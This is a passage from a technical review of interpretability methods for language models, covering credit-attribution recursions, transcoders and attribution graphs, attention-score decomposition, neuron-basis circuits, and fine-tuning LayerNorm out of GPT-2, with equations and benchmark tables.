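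This softmax rule is a first-order approximation that omits a constant term, so the scores no longer add up to the logit. Jantsch and colleagues accepted this because the alternative was numerically unstable. On 200 factual prompts, their normalised measure of the gap between the summed input scores and the logit was 0.73, where 0 means no gap. Multiplying inputs by ordinary gradients gave 1.01, about the value expected if the scores summed to zero.

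To test the token scores, they replaced embeddings with zero vectors. Disruption measures the correct token's probability after removing the highest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Recovery measures it when only those tokens remain, so higher is better. Both are areas under a curve as the number of tokens grows. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with disruption before the slash and recovery after it, were:

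| Method | Facts (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target Propagation | 5.79 / 33.88 | 17.73 / 92.51 | 69.34 / 99.51 |
| DePass | 9.17 / 25.45 | 19.29 / 78.45 | 85.49 / 69.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.92 / 24.49 | 17.92 / 79.53 | 81.29 / 92.41 |
| Average attention weights | 6.57 / 25.78 | 17.06 / 89.46 | 79.89 / 91.42 |
| Information Flow Routes | 16.15 / 11.88 | 50.16 / 62.51 | 91.63 / 91.12 |
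| Random order | 14.22 / 22.78 | 50.64 / 52.39 | 84.44 / 85.93 |

Target Propagation beat DePass and integrated gradients on every measure here. Average attention weights, a much cruder method, also beat DePass on every measure, so a good score on this test doesn't require an accurate account of the MLPs. The ranking also changes with the model. On facts in Qwen3-4B, DePass scored 6.24 / 26.74, better than Target Propagation's 6.54 / 22.37.

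Attribution on the SQuAD prompts took 129 seconds with Target Propagation, 5,452 with DePass and 5,371 with activation patching.

### Passing credit back through each lookup

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) treats attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation. Both compare the stream with a set of keys and use the results to weight a set of values. An MLP's keys are its neurons' input weights, and its values are their output vectors. The paper's method, UNPACK, starts with a direct logit attribution score for each component, then repeatedly passes these scores back to earlier components until they reach the token embeddings.

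The initial score is the dot product of the component's output with $d = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} \odot (u_w - \bar u)$, where $\sigma$ is the frozen final scale and $\bar u$ is the average unembedding vector. At every later step, UNPACK centres each component's output, divides it by the scale of the whole stream that the receiver reads, and multiplies the result by the gain.

A head's credit first goes to the positions it attended to, in proportion to the attention weight times how well the value matches the credit direction. In the version behind the main results, this first split uses the attention layer's actual output as the direction instead of $d$. The credit $I_s$ at each position then divides equally among the key, query and value routes. Within each route, earlier component $c$ receives

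$$I_c = \frac{1}{3}\, I_s\, \frac{\rho_c}{D(\rho)}, \qquad D(\rho) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_k \rho_k\Big)\max\Big(\Big|\sum_k \rho_k\Big|,\; \beta \sum_k |\rho_k|\Big)$$

For the key and query routes, $\rho_c$ is the component's contribution to the attention score through the key or the query. For the value route, it is the component's contribution to the value along the credit direction. Credit from the query route continues at the head's own position, and credit from the key and value routes continues at the attended position.

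An MLP's credit goes first to its neurons, according to their activations and output vectors, and then to the earlier components that contributed to each neuron's input.

The floor $\beta$, set to 0.8, prevents shares of credit from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two components contribute 5 and −4. Dividing by their sum of 1 would split one unit of credit into 5 and −4. With the floor, the denominator is 0.8 × (5 + 4) = 7.2, and the shares are 0.69 and −0.56. These add up to only 0.14, so most of the credit is lost.

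Chen and colleagues ran the recursion from individual heads in GPT-2 Small on 100 IOI prompts and ranked the earlier heads within the route that Wang and colleagues described. The table gives the median rank of the first head of the expected type and how often such a head was among the top 100 components.

| Connection in the IOI circuit | Route | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
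| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

With all routes combined, the median ranks were still between 2 and 4, but these rankings exclude heads in layer 0, the model's first layer. Early heads and MLP layers receive a lot of credit because so many paths lead back to them, whether or not they do anything specific to the task. A high total for a layer-0 component is therefore weak evidence that it matters for a particular prediction.

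The correct name received the most credit of any token on 97% of the prompts. Since the model copies that name, this might reveal little about the rest of the circuit, so Chen and colleagues also explained the logit of the wrong name, which appears twice. Its first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and its second only 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, a name in that second position received 23.9% of the credit for its own logit. This fits the known circuit, in which the repeated mention triggers suppression. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested.

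Chen and colleagues tested whether the strength of a link predicts a causal effect. They scored how much each component contributes to the attention scores or neuron inputs of later layers. They then subtracted its output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. In Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters, the average rank correlation between these two measures within a layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

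These correlations support the link scores, which UNPACK calculates before the recursion starts, but they don't test how the recursion divides credit. The researchers also chose only five components per layer, spread across the range of scores. Such components are easier to rank than ones with similar scores.

### Attention and MLPs in the same layer

A backward recursion has to match the model's block design. It should pass some of an MLP's credit to the attention heads in the same layer in GPT-2, where the blocks are serial, but none in Pythia, where they are parallel.

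Target Propagation builds in the serial order by using $t_{\text{mid}}$ for attention, and Jantsch and colleagues tested it only on serial models. For a parallel block, the equations imply

$$t_{\text{in}} = t_{\text{out}} + \sum_n g_n(t_{\text{out}}) + \sum_h g_h(t_{\text{out}})$$

Information Flow Routes would also need to change, because its graph treats the stream between attention and the MLP as a separate point, which a parallel block doesn't have. The detached Jacobian doesn't need to be adjusted, since automatic differentiation applies to whatever computation the model ran.

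Chen and colleagues apply UNPACK to both GPT-2 and Pythia. They describe a recursion that moves to a strictly lower layer at each step, but give no separate rule for parallel blocks. If a layer means a whole block, the recursion is correct for Pythia but misses the connections in GPT-2 from attention to the MLP in the same block. Counting attention as a layer below that MLP makes the rule correct for GPT-2 but would add false connections in Pythia. False connections make the sum of the contributions to a neuron's input differ from the recorded value, so anyone using the method can check for them by comparing the two.

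### How much the arbitrary choices matter

The model's computation does not determine how to divide credit among queries, keys and values. Target Propagation gives values half of a head's credit, while UNPACK gives them a third. Jantsch and colleagues argue that weighting the two inputs of a product equally is the natural choice when nothing is known about the task.

The choice of gate and up weights strongly affects component scores. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, Target Propagation with equal weights had a combined score (recovery minus disruption) of 87.7. Giving the gate 90% of the weight raised the score to 153.4, while giving it none lowered the score to 45.0. For input tokens in film reviews, equal weights were close to the best setting, scoring 38.3 against a maximum of 38.9. The best weights therefore depend on the task and on whether the analyst is scoring tokens or components. Tuning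 the weights on a test like this also requires interventions, which the method is meant to avoid.

UNPACK is similarly sensitive to which routes it includes. If all of a head's credit follows the key route, the correct name comes first on 21% of IOI prompts instead of 97%. In a test on 10 prompts, the correct name beat the other name's first mention on 100% of prompts with the floor and 70% without it. Any floor of 0.2 or more gave 100%, but the correct name's average share of the credit kept growing, from 22% at a floor of 0.2 to 42% at 2.0, so UNPACK's ranking of tokens is more trustworthy than its percentages.

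### Contribution and causal effect

All these scores describe how the model computed its output on one prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that this differs from what the model would compute after a change. Removing a component from the frozen model subtracts exactly its contribution, because the scales, attention patterns and gates stay fixed, whereas in the real model they can all change.

In the IOI circuit, removing the three name movers barely lowers the real model's logit difference, because of self-repair, but a frozen model would lose their full contribution. Ferrando and Voita count this immunity to self-repair as an advantage. It is useful for explaining the original prediction, but it causes errors when predicting what an edit to the model will do.

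The masking tests evaluate contribution scores by the effects of real removals, so they don't separate these two purposes. A method could describe the original computation perfectly and still do badly on them.

Jantsch and colleagues made a more direct comparison, scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with both Target Propagation and exact activation patching on 200 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a clear causal effect, the two scores always had the same sign and the rank correlation was 0.905. Across all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. On this task, the frozen model was good at finding the heads that matter, even though nothing in it can respond to a change.

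They expect the method to be less reliable where components act jointly, and the gated neuron is a simple example. Removing either A or B eliminates the whole output of 5.28, so the two effects add up to twice the output. No set of scores that sums to the output can predict both effects.

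## Replacement models and weights that hold across prompts

Freezing an MLP's gates leaves out what opened them, and the resulting connections hold for only one prompt. Transcoders address both problems by replacing the MLP with sparse features that have fixed input and output vectors. The connections between features are then linear, and an analyst can read part of each connection from the weights.

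### From MLPs to transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of an input feature for Polish surnames that might activate a certain feature in an MLP's output. A gradient through the MLP might show that the surname feature matters on one prompt. But the gradient depends on which neurons are active, so it doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish ones would still matter in another sentence.

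A transcoder is a network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. It has many more hidden units than the MLP but uses only a few at a time:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines what activates it, and its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it writes to the stream. Training minimises

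$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the second term keeps most activations at zero.

Let feature $i$ have activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and let feature $j$ in a later layer have encoder vector $e_j$. At the same token position, feature $i$ directly contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to the input of feature $j$. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product, called a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. Normalisation divides this contribution by the later layer's scale, as it does for neurons.

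Like an ordinary MLP, a transcoder contains a nonlinearity (a ReLU), and its units take inputs that are linear in the residual stream. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, argue that the transcoder's advantage is sparsity. A path through an MLP may cross thousands of neurons that respond to unrelated things, whereas few transcoder features are active and many have a recognisable meaning. The analysis can therefore stop at each feature and treat it as one step of the computation.

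The ReLU still matters for predicting the effect of removing a feature. If a feature activates only when its input exceeds 4, and two earlier features supply 2 and 3, removing either one switches the later feature off.

Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features from Pythia-410M and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. They also interpreted some features without any input text, by multiplying the encoder vector by the token embeddings. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the transcoder must read the residual stream from before the layer's attention.

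### Building the local replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to a whole model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

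$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

One reason for this design is that the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in many models. Normalisation then shrinks old information unless later layers write it again, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1.

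To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. This constant vector is called an error node.
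4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

If an MLP wrote (4, 1) and the transcoder gives (3.5, 1.5), the error node adds the difference, (0.5, −0.5). Error nodes have no inputs, so the graph can't show where their values come from. With error nodes included, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit on the prompt. The construction guarantees this match, as it does for the detached Jacobian, so it is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

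The team then draws an attribution graph, whose nodes are the token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ covers every route from the source's output at layer $\ell$ to the target's input, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Software computes it as a Jacobian that treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. The edge is the source's activation times $w$, so an activation of 3 and a $w$ of 0.4 give an edge of 1.2. The edges into a feature plus any biases add up to its input before the activation function, and one backward pass from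 the feature gives all of these edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node to sum to one. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node through paths of any length is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Keeping only the nodes that most influence the logits typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces how much of the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

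For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for "Digital", for example, activate features that promote a D in the right place. "National" has little influence, possibly because it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is open-source software that builds such graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

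### How closely the replacement matches the model

A harder test leaves out the error nodes and lets attention and normalisation run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model and their largest dictionary for it (10 million features). The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still gives this figure for full replacement.

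The team also tested whether the graphs predict the original model's behaviour. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it was 0.72. Part of this agreement may be automatic, because the experiments kept attention patterns fixed, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects then almost have to match the graph. A better test is whether effects that pass through further features also match it. To change the output, the team often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

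Another experiment made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with depth. The directions of the responses diverged gradually, but the magnitudes became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries.

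Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation denominators cause the errors in magnitude. In the original model, normalisation cancels any change that only lengthens the residual stream. With a fixed denominator, the extra length reaches the next layer and may increase its features' outputs, and the excess can build up from layer to layer. Recomputing the replacement model's denominators would test this explanation.

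Cross-layer features can also skip steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs for all 16 inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

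The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Adding a second decoder vector of equal norm raises the combined norm by only 41%, which usually increases the penalty less than activating another feature would. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the attribution from cross-layer features came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect because no one knows the true circuits in these models.

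### Global weights between features

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt. For two features at the same position, the part of their connection that runs only through the residual stream has the virtual weight

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Ameisen and colleagues call these input-independent connections global weights. This formula leaves out routes through other features and routes through attention heads, whose strength depends on the attention pattern.

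Global weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share one stream. Almost any two features have some virtual weight between them, even if they are never active together and the connection never affects the model. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They checked a sample of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text and found that, even among extremely large positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. In a model without normalisation, researchers can study interference without having to account for a changing scale.

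One remedy is to weight each connection by how active the source is when the target is active. The team calls this target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. These made-up values show what the correction does:

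| Relationship between the features | Virtual weight | Fraction | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Source very active whenever the target is | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Source always switches the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

In the 18-layer model, sorting a "say a game name" feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones. But a connection with a tiny virtual weight can still end up near the top of the list, as in the third row, so the ranking may reflect mostly which features occur together. TWERA also hides inhibition, because if one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two never appear together and their connection gets a score of zero.

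### Why addition was readable

Restricting the analysis to a narrow task is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues studied Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku on the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b are integers from 0 to 99. They kept only features active on at least 10 of the prompts. Because the task is finite, a plot of a feature's activation for every pair of numbers completely describes its activity on the task.

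Most of the remaining global weights made sense. Features for particular numbers or final digits feed lookup features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which in turn feeds features for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum, and the two paths together determine the answer.

The lookup step is necessary because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. For a feature's input $h$, this means

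$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If a feature were active for both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side would be positive, so the feature would also have to be active for 1+3 or 2+4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

Interventions supported this account. On 36+59, the team reversed the activations of the features for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the features for sums ending in 5 but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, so the wrong answers don't follow a simple rule.

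The addition example also showed how easily people can mislabel features. From ordinary text alone, the researchers had thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. For most topics, they have no complete plot they can use to correct such mistakes.

### Attributing the attention pattern

An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what a head moved but not why it attended to a particular position. For some prompts this makes the graph nearly useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph links the first "Sally" to the answer without showing that the heads attended there because that "Sally" also followed "Aunt". When the model answers B to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the letter B in the question to the B in the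 answer but omits the step that picked out 1945 as the right year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this information by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Ge and colleagues had used the same idea on GPT-2 Small in 2024. Let $v_i$ be the vector of feature $i$. If features with activations $a_i$ are present at the query position and features with activations $b_j$ at the key position, then

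$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}$$

In a model with normalisation, each vector first passes through a linearised version of the normalisation. The terms from each pair of vectors add up to the attention score, so an analyst can list the pairs that contributed most.

The next task is to find out which heads matter for an edge. Between transcoder features many layers apart, the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the stream at every layer and connect only features in adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, and head $h$ contributes

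$$a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ts}\; v_t^{\top} W^h_{OV}\, v_s$$

to it, where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight. The cost is that the original MLPs are back in the graph, so the edges through them are no longer linear and may hold for only one prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads matched features at the final "Aunt" with two kinds of features at "Sally", one for names in general and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-and-uncle features, but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many if they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect that other heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen, as in the Hydra effect.

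For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Reducing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

This method explains attention scores, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at competing positions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take this competition into account with a method called ACC++. It needs one forward pass and no replacement model, patching or second prompt. To explain why a head attends from one token to another, it

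1. splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition;
2. treats each earlier component's output along each direction as a separate candidate signal;
3. uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight after the softmax;
4. removes the highest-scoring signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.

A signal that raises the scores of all positions equally leaves the attention unchanged, so it gets no credit. The method then repeats these steps for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

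On the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 87 nodes and 215 edges with ACC++, down from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges with its predecessor, ACC. In GPT-2 Small, the number of edges fell from 639 to 154. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted text that produced the signal better than it fitted random text. Descriptions passed this test, which shows only that they fit better than chance, for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

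The circuits differed from prompt to prompt, depending mainly on the order of the two names in GPT-2 Small and more on the wording in Pythia-160M. One of GPT-2's name movers received different signals depending on the order. When the correct name came second, several heads marked it as the second item of a pair. ACC++ can identify a signal sent by an MLP, but it doesn't trace what caused that signal.

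Another option is to train the model to use less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-2 with sparse attention needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than the ordinary model to account for 90% of the attribution.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and introduce errors of their own, so researchers have reconsidered whether ordinary neurons are good enough. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse, but their test zeroed all neurons with low activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead chose neurons by their attribution scores under RelP, including its rule that freezes attention patterns. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, matching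 circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked 23 by hand, which fell into groups for concepts such as "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier transcoder study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had found the same groups. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Because these connections rely on frozen gates and the half-rule, they describe only this prompt, unlike the global weights between transcoder features.

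The two approaches may overlap more than they seem to. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features whose input and output vectors closely match those of a single neuron. These features account for roughly half of all feature activations in late layers. The remaining features vary more between training runs and don't match the MLP's own Jacobian, so it is doubtful that they reflect steps in the original computation.

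Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from only the most active neurons and a small trained linear map. It matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on predictions.

Transcoder features represented very specific concepts much better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching feature and the best-matching neuron, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but harder to interpret over their full range.

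## Models with the normalisation removed

Most of the methods so far hold the normalisation scale fixed while calculating contributions, although the running model recomputes it at every token. Researchers can also change the model so that the scale is fixed. They can then fold the rest of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, so each virtual weight is the same on every input. Direct logit attribution becomes exact in such a model, so its error for the heads of GPT-2 Small fell from 49% to zero.

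### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Researchers have trained toy language models without normalisation from the start, but larger ones tend to become unstable. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim (2024) therefore started with the already trained GPT-2 Small and replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. This seemed feasible because the standard deviation doesn't vary much between texts.

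Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model. Heimersheim removed them in stages, training on OpenWebText (an open recreation of GPT-2's training data) after each removal so that the other weights could adapt:

1. the LayerNorm before each MLP;
2. the LayerNorm before attention, but only for queries and keys;
3. the same LayerNorm for values;
4. the final LayerNorm.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, averaged over tokens and measured in nats. Each removal raised the loss from about 3.0 to 3.5, or sometimes 5, and 10 to 100 training steps usually brought it back below 3.1. If too much changed at once, the loss reached about 8 and rarely recovered.

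The first token's residual stream vector is much longer than the others, so Heimersheim gave it a separate average. For the value inputs, which were the hardest to convert, he also applied that average to end-of-text tokens. According to the workshop version, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, the whole process took 500 million tokens. The resulting model's loss was within about 0.05 of the original's.

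Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They use a single average $\bar\sigma$ for all positions:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The typical scale drifts during fine-tuning, so they measure $\bar\sigma$ just before each removal. For the two larger models, they smooth it over recent batches. An auxiliary loss evens out the scale across positions:

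$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final residual stream at one position, and $\hat\sigma$ is its average over the batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The table gives the training steps at which each group was removed, from the first layer to the last. Each step uses about half a million tokens.

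| LayerNorm removed | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Before the MLPs | 20–42 | 50–238 |
| For queries and keys | 44–66 | 242–430 |
| For values | 68–101 | 434–716 |
| Final | 104 | 722 |
| End of fine-tuning | 300 | 800 |

Removing LayerNorm took 1.5 hours on a single GPU for GPT-2 Small and 26 hours for GPT-2 XL. The larger models needed a lot of tuning, and some runs failed, most often because gradients exploded while LayerNorm was being removed from the value inputs.

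### What removal costs

Fine-tuning alone changes a model, so Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned copies that kept LayerNorm, for the same number of steps. The table shows the loss on OpenWebText before the slash and the loss on the Pile, a more varied collection of text, after it. They filtered out Pile sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
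|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 / 2.790 | 3.013 / 2.811 | 3.080 / 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 / 2.539 | 2.739 / 2.572 | 2.764 / 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 / 2.435 | 2.624 / 2.507 | 2.638 / 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 / 2.374 | 2.480 / 2.382 | 2.505 / 2.399 |

Models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.009 to 0.067 higher than fine-tuned copies that kept it, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1% to 6.5%. For GPT-2 Large on the filtered Pile, most of the gap between the original model and the one without LayerNorm comes from fine-tuning itself. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap between the copies with and without LayerNorm.

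On the unfiltered Pile, the mean loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused the high mean. In each, the high losses began at a tab, line break or form feed (an old page-break character) that followed a line break, a combination absent from the fine-tuning data. The loss on individual tokens reached 5 million. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01.

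The equations suggest why such extreme values are possible. LayerNorm gives the final stream a fixed length before the gain and unembedding, which limits the size of every logit. With a constant divisor, an unusual input can lengthen the stream and increase the logits without limit.

The researchers have also weakened their conclusion. In July 2025, they wrote that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, Baroni and colleagues' abstract described it only as not essential at inference for comparable performance. The ICLR 2026 version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to "these models", meaning the GPT-2 family. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since a model can use LayerNorm and still learn to work without it.

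### Attention sinks and confidence neurons

Without LayerNorm, the first token's residual stream in GPT-2 Medium stays between roughly 300 and 500 in length in every layer, much like the other tokens', instead of jumping to about 3,600. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs that didn't use it.

Attention sinks became less common but didn't disappear. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. So most sinks don't require a very long vector at the first position, at least in the retrained model.

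Confidence neurons, also called entropy neurons, stop working without the final normalisation scale. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm, but replacing the neurons' activations with averages affected the loss only when LayerNorm was present.

Part of the change comes from fine-tuning, which weakened these neurons even when LayerNorm stayed. Their role also varies with model size. In a post about the work, Baroni and colleagues report that the top three neurons have about a tenth as much effect in GPT-2 XL as in GPT-2 Small, and that in GPT-2 XL they increase confidence instead of reducing it.

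The models without LayerNorm are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the disabled neurons explain only part of this. Attention and MLP layers now receive inputs that vary more in magnitude, which may also make the model's uncertainty estimates less accurate.

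### Tapering the normalisation

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove the normalisations together instead of one at a time. Their replacement for RMSNorm mixes the normal operation with a fixed one:

$$\text{TaperNorm}(x) = g\,\frac{x}{r} \odot \gamma + (1 - g)\,c\,x \odot \tilde\gamma$$

The gate $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0 during training. Before the gate falls, the method sets the constant $c$ so that the two halves match as closely as possible and copies $\gamma$ into $\tilde\gamma$. At the end, only multiplication by a fixed vector remains, and it folds into the next weights.

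Kanavalau and colleagues find that the final normalisation has a special role in training. It prevents a model from reducing its loss by lengthening the final stream, for the same reason that gradient attributions sum to zero. Without it, the model can reduce its loss just by making its logits larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 2 and the only alternative's is 0. Doubling the stream's length makes the logits 4 and 0, and the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text.

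They call this "logit chasing", and they prevent it with an auxiliary loss that pulls the final scale towards a fixed target. The Baroni method's target is the current batch's average, so it evens out the scales without stopping them all from growing together. Logit chasing might therefore contribute to those models' overconfidence. Measuring calibration in models from both methods would help test this.

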